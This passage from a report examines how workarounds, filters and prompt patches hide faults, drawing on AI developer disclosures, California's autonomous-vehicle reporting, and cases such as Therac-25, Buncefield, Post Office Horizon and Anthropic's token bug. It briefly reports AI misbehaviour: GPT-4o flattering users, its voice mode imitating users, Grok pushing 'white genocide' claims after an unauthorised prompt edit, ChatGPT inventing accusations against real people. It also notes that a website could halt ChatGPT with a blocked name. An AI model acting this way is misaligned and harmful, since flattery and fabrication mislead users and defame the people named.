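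A change database is a better starting point than any of the incident laws, because a team can enter a prompt patch in it without waiting for harm. If the hospital's developer wrote "chatbot quotes old leaflet" as the reason for the line about fasting times, a successor could learn why the line is there. But a change database records when something changed, so finding out which patches are still in force means reading every entry and working out which later changes cancelled earlier ones. Measures that don't change the software, such as the nurse's reading and the telephone bookings, may never get an entry.

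Other suggestions in the playbook would fill some of these gaps. NIST recommends keeping track of how people and AI systems work together, and documenting the risks that an organisation has accepted or passed on to others, including its customers. The playbook also mentions rules that restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts, as the dose filter does. NIST suggests reviewing the root cause when staff have bypassed or switched off a system or component, and setting criteria for putting an updated version back into service, which work like a closing condition. An organisation that followed all of these suggestions would have most of a register's contents, but spread over several documents with no common entry. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

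ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for AI management systems, covers faults in its clause on nonconformity, meaning failure to meet a requirement. An organisation must control and correct the nonconformity, consider whether to eliminate its cause, and record the nature of the problem, the actions it took and their results. The standard therefore separates stopping a problem's effects from removing its cause, and a compensating measure only stops the effects. An auditor could ask for the record and see that the cause remains. However, the clause may not cover a known limit that the organisation accepted from the start, because it applies only to failures to meet a requirement.

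### What developers publish about prompts

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has published one of the clearest records of a prompt patch. In May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated history of every change to a file. On 15 July it explained a further change. When users asked Grok for its surname, which it doesn't have, it had searched the web and picked up a joke that linked it with Hitler. When they asked for its opinion, it had looked up what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. xAI rewrote parts of the prompt to stop this. Readers could see the fault, the measure and the date, though not what would allow xAI to remove the new lines.

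In May xAI had also promised a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock and deal with problems its automated systems missed. The work of such a team doesn't appear on GitHub. The public can't tell how large the team was, how long it lasted, how many answers it caught or whether xAI kept its own records.

Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but the prompts often don't include the reasons for their wording. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 gave the end of January 2025 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. It also stated that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 presidential election, which the model should have known. The line may have made up for a real weakness, since training data usually contain less about the last few months before the limit, or it may have been left over from an older model. Readers of the prompt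 can't tell which, and Anthropic's staff could tell only if someone had recorded the reason elsewhere.

OpenAI's account of a failed GPT-4o update in April 2025, which made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, describes a patch from beginning to end. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the effect quickly, and on Monday began to restore the previous version of the model. OpenAI probably found the patch easy to explain in public because it already had a repair. Companies have less reason to write about a patch that they expect to keep for years.

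### What they publish about filters

System cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, sometimes describe a filter and the fault it compensates for in more detail than any prompt does. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, disclosed that in rare cases the model's voice mode had imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added a classifier, a smaller program that compares the voice in the output with the approved one and ends the conversation if they differ. The card described the imitation as a continuing weakness of the model, reported how well the classifier performed in tests, and warned that the classifier might wrongly end some conversations in languages other than English. This would be a good register entry if it also had an owner and a closing condition. But the card describes the product at launch, so it would not show any later change to the filter.

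In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It called the step precautionary because it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that the model was below the capability threshold for requiring them, which is close to a closing condition. An accompanying report described the layers of protection, which no incident had prompted.

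Google has not published all the changes it has made to AI Overviews. On 30 May 2024, after the feature had advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, Google announced more than a dozen technical improvements but described only some of them, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satirical pages and limits on the searches that produce a summary. It published no list of the searches it had blocked. When the Guardian asked about the liver test summaries in January 2026, Google replied that it doesn't comment on individual removals. Outsiders can't tell from this reply whether Google keeps an internal list of its blocks, with an owner for each.

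### The fields of incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of events in which an AI system is alleged to have caused harm or nearly done so. An entry has a date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed or nearly harmed, and links to the reports. Editors can also attach an official response from the company, which may mention a patch, but no field records whether the patch is still in force. A company that withdrew a filter after two years would have no event to submit unless someone was harmed or nearly harmed.

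The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It covers hazards as well as incidents, so the hospital could report the misfiled chest-pain messages before any patient was hurt and mention the nurse's reading in the description. Her reading would be a detail in a report about the chatbot, and that detail would stay unchanged if the hospital later moved her to another ward.

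## Automated vehicles, where takeovers and crashes are reported separately

For more than a decade, California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads to report collisions and, separately, disengagements, in which a human or the system ends automated driving. Disengagement reports provide the kind of count that the AI laws in the previous section leave out. A test driver does much the same job as the triage nurses in the hospital example, and a disengagement report is roughly a count of the problems the driver caught. It also includes some takeovers where nothing would have gone wrong, because drivers have to act before they can be sure.

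### Two forms and two deadlines

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, in which a company can charge for rides or sell its vehicles. Under the rules that applied until 2026, a disengagement was a deactivation of the automated mode because the technology had detected a failure, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company reported its disengagements to the DMV once a year on form OL 311R, which covered the 12 months to 30 November and was due on 1 January. The report gave the company's mileage and described where, why and in what conditions the disengagements happened. Companies reported collisions that caused any injury or property damage separately, on form OL 316, within ten days.

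California required disengagement reports only for the two testing stages. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies don't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, and the reports also leave out simulations and tests on private roads or in other states. The reports therefore don't cover Waymo's paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco, where the public depends on the system.

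### What the takeovers showed

Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove about 424,000 miles and had 341 disengagements. Google replayed takeovers in a simulator and concluded that in 13 cases the car would have hit something if the driver had not stepped in. In two of those cases, the object was a traffic cone. The drivers prevented all 13 collisions, so a record of crashes alone would have missed them. The estimate comes from an interested party and depends on Google's simulator and its assumptions about what other road users would have done, but without the reporting rule there might have been no public estimate at all.

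The reports can also show a change within one company. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, a fall from about 2,040 miles per disengagement to about 650. The group took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. It may be, but the rate could also have fallen because Nuro moved its tests to harder streets, put a new vehicle on the road or told its drivers to be more careful. Waymo, which drove 3,346,708 test miles in 2025, and Zoox, which drove 1,213,646, both improved their rates.

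The DMV's annual announcement doesn't list collision counts alongside disengagements. To see whether a company with more takeovers also has more crashes, a reader has to combine two sets of records. Even then, the company's crashes may include some from its commercial service, which has no takeover records to compare.

### Why the rates resist comparison

The press ranked companies by miles per disengagement anyway. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first for 2020 with 29,944.69 miles and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, second with 28,520.34. These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, because Waymo's was based on only 21 disengagements and Cruise's on 27. Two more disengagements for Waymo would have reversed the order.

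More data would not have made the companies' disengagement rates comparable, because they drove on different roads and applied different thresholds. The Robot Report notes that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. Suppose two companies each run identical software over 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 200 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash is close, and they do so ten times. The second company's rate is 20 times lower, although its tests are more dangerous.

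A published ranking also gives companies a reason to report fewer disengagements. They can do this by improving the software, but also by choosing easier roads, interpreting the definition narrowly or discouraging drivers from intervening. Readers can't tell from the reports which of these happened.

Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies themselves questioned the data, but that it was the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The rate was therefore a poor safety measure. The individual descriptions of what went wrong were more useful, but few rankings used them.

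### Help from a distant office

When a company takes the safety driver out of the car, the car still meets situations it can't handle, and much of the driver's compensating work moves to remote staff. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted text of the 2026 rules, distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice so that it can continue its trip, for example by confirming that it may go around a parked lorry. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Because the automated system stays in control when an assistant helps, there may be no deactivation, and therefore no disengagement, even if the car could not have continued without help.

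Cruise gave one of the few public figures for how often automated vehicles use remote assistance. In November 2023, it told CNBC that its cars started a session every four to five miles on average, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, put the share of driving time with remote assistance at 2–4%. Cruise said its cars often requested help before they were certain to need it, so a session does not necessarily indicate a fault. Cruise's 2020 disengagement rate was far lower, at one per 28,520 miles, but the two figures count different things in different years, so their ratio would be meaningless. Of the two, the law required Cruise to report only disengagements, and the assistance rate became public because journalists asked about it.

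A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why the number of sessions matters. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. This is decompensation, as in the hospital example, because the limit on how many requests remote staff could answer became visible only once demand exceeded it. A monthly count of requests might have given earlier warning.

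### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles in the United States to report crashes since 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It also covers cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash crosses a threshold of harm. The report is due within five days if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The amendment significantly eased some of the earlier duties, according to the law firm Sidley's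 summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

Because of the 30-second window, a company can't avoid reporting a crash by arguing that a test driver had grabbed the wheel two seconds before impact. If the driver takes over and avoids the crash, the order requires no report. Remote assistance also enters the federal record only when there is a crash.

Crash reports have the advantage of covering commercial service as well as tests, and it is harder to dispute whether a car hit something than whether a takeover was necessary. They can also reveal a pattern. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after 16 injury-free collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. However, NHTSA warns that its charts can add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same one.

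### What California requires now

The California DMV began consulting on new rules in April 2025 and adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The new rules abolish the disengagement report. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary interventions. The industry had opposed any expansion of the old reports and argued for measures more directly linked to safety.

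Several narrower reports replace it. The first three in the table become mandatory 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of adoption.

| New report | What a company must report | Testing stage | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably | With a driver | Monthly |
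| Immobilisation | A driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Without a driver | Monthly |
| Hard braking | The car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Both | Monthly |
| Collision | The federal crash report | Both | As in the federal order |

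In its February 2026 announcement, the DMV said the reports on system failures and immobilisations also cover deployment, which would close the largest gap in the old record. The collision rule keeps the June 2025 federal requirements in force in California even if NHTSA rescinds its order.

A system failure report gives the time, location and cause in plain language. Companies must report every such failure, even when a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine, but they still decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction. If a driver takes over because the car seems to be passing a cyclist too closely, one company may record a perception failure and another may attribute the takeover to a cautious driver. Differing thresholds for intervening made the old rates hard to compare, and the new reports depend instead on what each company calls a malfunction.

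The braking report is much harder to manipulate because sensors measure the deceleration. It should pick up some near misses in which the car avoided a crash by braking, though it will also include sensible braking for a child who runs into the road. The DMV originally proposed that companies applying for a driverless permit also describe what contributed to each braking event and what they did about it, but dropped this after objections that it would be burdensome. Those descriptions could have identified new compensating measures soon after companies introduced them. The DMV can still ask for such information about a particular incident.

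The immobilisation report is the only one of the new reports that covers remote staff. The company must record how long the car stood still, whether the automated system or a remote assistant tried to move it first, and how it finally left the lane. It must also record whether the car blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks, and whether others from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. A car that stops, gets advice and drives on by itself generally doesn't count as immobilised. Immobilisation reports therefore include cases where remote help wasn't enough but leave out most of the cases it resolved, which makes them more like incident reports than the old disengagement reports were.

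The rules do regulate remote staff in other ways. Remote drivers need a DMV permit and a clean driving record. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence but no permit, because the DMV accepted that they don't perform the driving task and often change jobs. Since 1 July 2026 companies have also had to run an emergency telephone line that staff answer within 30 seconds. Companies must describe when a car signals for help, how fast staff respond, how long the signal takes, and how they decide how many assistants to have on duty. These descriptions would help an official judge whether a company had planned for a surge like the one during the power cut. But companies don't have to include the number of remote assistance sessions in any regular report, so the official could not check the plan against actual demand.

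One part of the rules does resemble a register. A company that applies for a deployment permit must list the conditions in which its vehicles can't drive reliably, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and must apply for an amendment before removing one from the list. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also lets the department impose restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a safety driver in the car. The DMV lifts a restriction when the company has shown how it dealt with the deficiency behind it, so both the reason for the restriction and the condition for ending it are on file. If a company restricts its own cars, as Waymo did after one drove into floodwater, the DMV gets a copy of any defect report the company files with NHTSA. The company doesn't have to list the other measures it has added to keep the cars running.

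## Case reports of compensations that hid a fault

California's disengagement reports gave the public a rough count of the faults test drivers were catching. Few other organisations publish such a count, and some don't know that anyone is catching faults. In the six cases that follow, a compensating measure hid a fault for months or years.

### Therac-20 and Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six cancer patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes in detail the software error behind two of these overdoses, both fatal, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

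The machine could treat patients with X-rays or with electrons. X-rays need a much stronger beam, because a metal target converts only part of the beam into X-rays. In March 1986 an experienced, fast operator at Tyler typed "x" by mistake, went back, changed it to "e" for electrons and pressed return through the other fields. One part of the software had already read the first entry and did not register her correction during the roughly eight seconds it took to set the magnets. Another part did register it and moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

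The Therac-20, an older machine, had the same error, and AECL had reused some of its software in the Therac-25. But the Therac-20 also had independent electronic circuits that monitored the beam. When the settings didn't match, the circuits kept the beam from turning on and a fuse blew or a breaker tripped, so no patient received an overdose.

At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses on the Therac-20 had been blowing since the day the machine arrived, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started and then not at all for months. Staff knew about the fuses but not about the underlying error. Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, heard about the Tyler accidents and tried to produce the same fault on his machine, but failed at first. Two months later he worked out that new students edited the screen in unusual ways and that certain sequences of edits went with blown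 fuses. He told the FDA, which told other users of the machine.

The Therac-20's circuits were a general safeguard that compensated for this particular error by accident. Any good safety record the machine had came from the software and the circuits together, so it was no longer evidence that the software was safe once AECL built a machine that relied largely on software.

A record of patient injuries would have shown nothing wrong with the Therac-20. The Therac-25 did injure patients, but AECL didn't connect the cases. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had received an overdose the previous summer. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. The hospital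 put it back into service, and a second patient received an overdose four days later. Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, then worked with the operator and found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he told them to type faster.

The Therac-25 often stopped for no serious reason, and the operator's usual workaround was to press "P" to continue. In March 1986, she did this after the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, and the patient felt a second shock.

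This is an unusually clear case of masking because the same error was present in two machines, one with the protective circuits and one without. However, Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Leveson and Turner also caution that coding errors cause few computer-related accidents, and that most come from mistakes in specifying what the software should do. Hardware protection is also less independent than it was. According to Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

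### Buncefield, 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. At 3.05 am the tank's gauge stuck. The control room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's three alarms could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it didn't work either. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and shortly after six the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The fire burned for five days.

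The official account by the regulators responsible for major accident hazards, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), reports that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by "stowing" it, which meant raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it stuck. Howard's *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) points out that the gauge was working each time the engineer left, so he appeared to have solved the problem. Apparently nobody considered fitting a new gauge head.

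The eight supervisors knew that the gauge stuck, but each may have known about only a few of the failures. If only one supervisor dealt with each failure and the failures were spread evenly among them, each would have seen the gauge stick about twice in three months, which doesn't sound alarming.

No written record listed all the failures. Supervisors logged only some of them as faults. The 14 failures weren't in the site's electronic defect log, and the Operations Manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. The regulators say that staff were especially likely to skip the log when a fault seemed to go away quickly, for example after stowing. Morrison's account of the engine plant predicts the same gap in the records.

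Handover between shifts didn't fill the gap. Supervisors tried to allow 15 unpaid minutes for it. The handover form covered only one of the three pipelines that brought fuel to the depot, and it described the situation at the end of the shift, so it wouldn't have shown a gauge that stuck at two in the morning and was moving again by three. There was no accident to report either, because none of the earlier failures had made the tank overflow.

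The high-level switch could have made a stuck gauge harmless, but it only worked if a padlock held its test lever in position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they didn't fit it. The site's managers never looked at the gauge and switch faults together. The depot depended more on each device when the other was unreliable, and the switch was often out of action. In April 2004, staff knew that the tank's previous switch wasn't working, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a working switch.

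The supervisors also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when a tank was nearly full. One asked for a backup switch because the gauge system was becoming unreliable. A manager who asked why the clock was there might have learned more than he could from the defect log.

All this came to light only after the explosion. Investigators worked on the case for over four years and could not publish some of their findings until the criminal trials had ended. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the measured level didn't match the amount of fuel flowing in, which would have flagged a stuck gauge without anyone having to log it.

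### Post Office Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon, the accounting and till system that Fujitsu ran for it, across its British branches in 2000. The Post Office held subpostmasters, who run the branches, responsible when a branch had less cash than Horizon showed. The judgment's *Technical Appendix* (Fraser, 2019) reports that Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, so a fault that affected one transaction in a million would occur about six times a day.

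In one of the faults, named after the Dalmellington branch, the delivery screen could stay open after a user recorded a cash delivery of £8,000. Each further press of Enter recorded the same £8,000 again, so the branch appeared to be short of money that had never existed. Thandi (2021), in *Historic KELS Determination and Closure*, a draft Post Office review, dates this fault from 2010 to 2016. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office had not told its subpostmasters about the problem, although support staff knew Fujitsu planned a code change for March 2016.

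Fujitsu kept a ticket for each problem in its incident system, PEAK, and an entry for each fault in its known error log. Each entry gave the fault's priority, the team that should handle it and any workaround. When a fault occurred again, the new ticket cited the existing log entry. EPRI wants power plants to link workaround lists to work orders in a similar way.

Andrew Parsons, a solicitor for the Post Office, asked Fujitsu about the log in September 2016 (*Quick query*, 2016). Fujitsu replied that it often closed an entry once a software release had fixed the fault, but left some open because following the workaround was easier. It had kept the log since the first day of the service and didn't believe the Post Office had ever asked for it.

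Fujitsu's support staff could look up known faults, but subpostmasters could not and saw only a shortfall. The Post Office attributed such shortfalls to carelessness, mistakes or crime by the people running the branches, and it prosecuted many of them. Experts for both sides later agreed that a ticket was unlikely to show whether anyone had compensated the branch, because tickets typically stop when the developers have done their work. It was also hard to tell from the log who had lost money. In emails published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, Fujitsu warned that there was no easy way to analyse its data by branch.

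The log became public through a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. They asked for it in April 2016, and over the next 15 months or so the Post Office gave a series of reasons why they shouldn't have it:

- In its first reply, it said that the log, "if they exist", was not relevant.
- In October 2016, it accepted that the log existed. Fujitsu had found no entries about its core audit log, the basic record of transactions, and the Post Office argued that the remaining entries had nothing to do with the claims.
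- In July 2017, it said that the log was not in its control and that, as far as it knew, no issue in it could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts.

Fraser (2019), the judge, rejected all of this in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*. He found that the Post Office had a contractual right to Fujitsu's log, that many of the issues in it could affect branch accounts, and that Fujitsu had repeatedly given the Post Office wrong information about the log. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, finally inspected it at Fujitsu's offices. The entries referred to the incident tickets, which the subpostmasters' side had not known about, and the Post Office later disclosed more than 218,000 of them. About 5,000 further log entries, mostly earlier versions that Fujitsu had said it no longer held, appeared in October 2019, after the trial.

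The entries led the experts to the bugs. The Post Office's own expert called the entries "a rich source of evidence" and accepted 11 of the bugs in his written evidence. The judge concluded that, without the log, neither he nor the experts would have learned how extensive the faults were. By June 2021, the Post Office and Fujitsu were reviewing 63 old entries about faults that might have cost subpostmasters money. They could not retest some of these faults. For example, one fault from 2000 to 2010, which could make a cash transfer count twice, was in code that Fujitsu had since replaced.

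Horizon is evidence that a separate record is not enough. The log was separate from the incident tickets, linked to them, and in use for 16 years before the subpostmasters asked for it. It helped support staff deal with calls, but the people losing money couldn't read it, and the customer pursuing them for the money hadn't asked to.

### Anthropic's dropped tokens

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a workaround that hid a fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes failed to output the most probable word, and it added a workaround. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had found and fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a different fault.

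A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the program should always pick the most probable token.

To avoid producing nonsense, Anthropic's program considers only the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 99%. To find them, it has to sort the tokens by probability. The models are so large that each is spread over tens of chips or more, so the program must combine results from many chips before it can sort.

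#### The precision mismatch

Claude's probabilities were stored in a 16-bit format, which keeps two or three significant digits. The vector processors in the chips, Google's TPUs, work natively in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven. To save time, the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, was allowed to carry out some steps in 32 bits and leave others in 16.

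This simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how a token can get lost. Suppose the most probable next word is "mat", with a probability of 0.4010.

1. One step looks for the highest probability on the list. It works in 32 bits and gets 0.4010.
2. Another step discards every word whose probability is lower than the highest. It works in 16 bits, where the nearest available number to 0.4010 is about 0.4004.
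3. Since 0.4004 is lower than 0.4010, the program discards "mat", the best word on the list.

Each step is reasonable, and the fault arises only because the two use different precision. The December workaround dealt with the case Anthropic had noticed, in which the best token disappeared at temperature zero. By 11 August 2025, its engineers had traced the problem to the mismatch and written a short program that reproduced it. They also realised that this wasn't a compiler bug, because the compiler was doing what its settings allowed. They rewrote the code that chooses tokens to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround. Anthropic dates the change to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

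#### The fault underneath

Top-k selection means finding the k most probable tokens on a list. If the candidates are "mat" (0.40), "rug" (0.25), "floor" (0.15) and some less likely words, the top three are "mat", "rug" and "floor". Finding them exactly takes time when the list is long, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method.

An approximate method can, for example, divide the list into groups and keep only the most likely word in each. If "rug" and "floor" are in the same group, the method drops "floor" and may keep "sofa" instead. This does little harm, because the method only makes mistakes about less likely words. It always keeps "mat", which is the most likely word in any group.

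This guarantee failed on Anthropic's chips. A compiler bug sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong results, and it could even drop the most probable token, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). For about eight months, the December workaround hid this bug. Anthropic's engineers knew about the workaround and the symptom they had written it for, but none of them knew it was also hiding the top-k bug.

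#### How it came to light

The bug was hard to pin down because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The test code gave the right answer on an ordinary processor.

Two unrelated faults were also degrading Claude's answers at the time. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and the other put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Users complained, but their reports didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could look at.

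Anthropic confirmed the top-k fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users had reported similar problems. It couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to exact top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller speed penalty than before, and began working with the compiler's developers on a fix.

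The engineers had done most of what keeping a register would have required. They knew what the workaround was for, found the cause, and removed the workaround only when they thought they had fixed it. But their closing condition was incomplete because it covered only the fault they knew about. A removal test that compared output with and without the workaround at many batch sizes, before the change reached users, might have caught the second fault. It might also have missed it, since the bug could disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

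InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code). Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on the systems that serve users, and better debugging tools, none of which is a list of the workarounds still in its code.

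### Google Photos and the blocked label

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer there, said the company was temporarily dropping the label while it worked on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

In January 2018, Wired tested Google Photos with tens of thousands of pictures, many of animals. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing. Google confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla" since 2015 and that it also blocked the other three words. It added that image labelling was still at an early stage and far from perfect. The Cloud Vision service that Google sold to other companies could still label gorillas, so the block did not apply to all of Google's image recognition.

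The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023, and the app still couldn't find a gorilla. Google had introduced the block as a stopgap eight years earlier but now kept it as policy, saying that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

News coverage in 2015 reported the original fault and the first blocked word, but the public didn't know how far the block extended or how long it would last until journalists tested it. The AI Incident Database lists the mislabelling as an event, and on that kind of record the matter was over within days. The block may well have been the right decision, but because the app never uses the blocked labels, users can't tell whether the software behind it would still make the same mistake.

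### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would break off its reply and show an error message. People then found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Some of the people whose names were blocked had already complained about false claims from ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. Turley, an American law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. At least in these two cases, the underlying fault was probably the model's tendency to make up claims about real people, and the compensating measure was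 a filter that cut off any reply containing the name.

OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and that the name should not have been blocked. It told TechCrunch that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but gave no details of the tools or the process. Within days ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but the other names still stopped it. OpenAI did not publish a list of blocked names or its reasons for blocking them.

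Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble when developers used OpenAI's models directly. The filter was therefore part of the ChatGPT product, and the underlying model could still write about these people, truthfully or not. The filter also prevented anyone who shared one of the names from getting ChatGPT's help with a letter that contained it, and a website could in principle interrupt ChatGPT by including a blocked name in its text.

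Unlike the other filters and safeguards in these cases, this one became noticeable because it blocked too much. If it had replaced each blocked reply with a polite refusal, users might have taken much longer to notice the pattern.

### How these cases came to be known

These cases became known because a compensation failed or somebody noticed it, so they don't show how often compensations hide faults. If fuses had gone on blowing in Chicago and AECL had never built the Therac-25, there would be no case to report.

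The selection also favours severe cases and organisations that were forced to disclose what happened. The details of Horizon came out because a court could order the Post Office to hand over documents, and those of Buncefield came from a criminal investigation. Anthropic published its account voluntarily but wrote that it doesn't usually share this level of technical detail. The least explained cases are Google Photos and ChatGPT, where journalists and users had to work out what happened from the outside.

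| Case | Fault | What compensated | Who knew | Where it was written down | What incident records showed | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-20 and Therac-25 | Software missed fast corrections to a prescription | Protective circuits on the Therac-20 | Staff knew about blown fuses, nobody about the error | No known record of the link | No overdoses on the Therac-20; unconnected injuries on the Therac-25 | Deaths on a machine without the circuits |
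| Buncefield | Tank gauge stuck, cause unknown | Supervisors freed it or called the contractor | Supervisors, but not the manager who needed the total | Some failures logged, but not in the defect log | No overflow until the explosion | Explosion and criminal investigation |
| Horizon | Many bugs, some of which created false shortfalls | Workarounds by support staff | Fujitsu's support staff | Known error log, separate from incident tickets | Tickets for single problems; shortfalls blamed on branches | Lawsuit and disclosure of the log |
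| Anthropic | Compiler bug in approximate top-k | Workaround for a different fault | Engineers knew about the workaround, nobody about the bug | In the code | Nothing until August 2025, then mixed complaints | Removal of the workaround |
| Google Photos | Software labelled Black people as gorillas | Blocked labels | Google; the public knew only part | No public list | One event in 2015 | Tests by journalists in 2018 and 2023 |
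| ChatGPT names | Probably false claims about real people, and privacy requests | Filter that ended the reply | OpenAI | No public list | Earlier complaints by some of those named | Users who hit the filter |

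## Field studies and surveys of people who compensate for systems

Researchers can avoid the selection bias of the six cases above by watching people on ordinary working days. They have done this most thoroughly in hospitals, where nurses were making up for missing supplies and awkward software long before generative AI.

### Nurses who fix a problem and move on

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. They counted 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Twenty-eight were errors, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy she turned out not to need. The other 166 were what they call problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing, wrong or late. For example, medicines failed to arrive, or the kitchen sent ordinary meals to diabetic patients.

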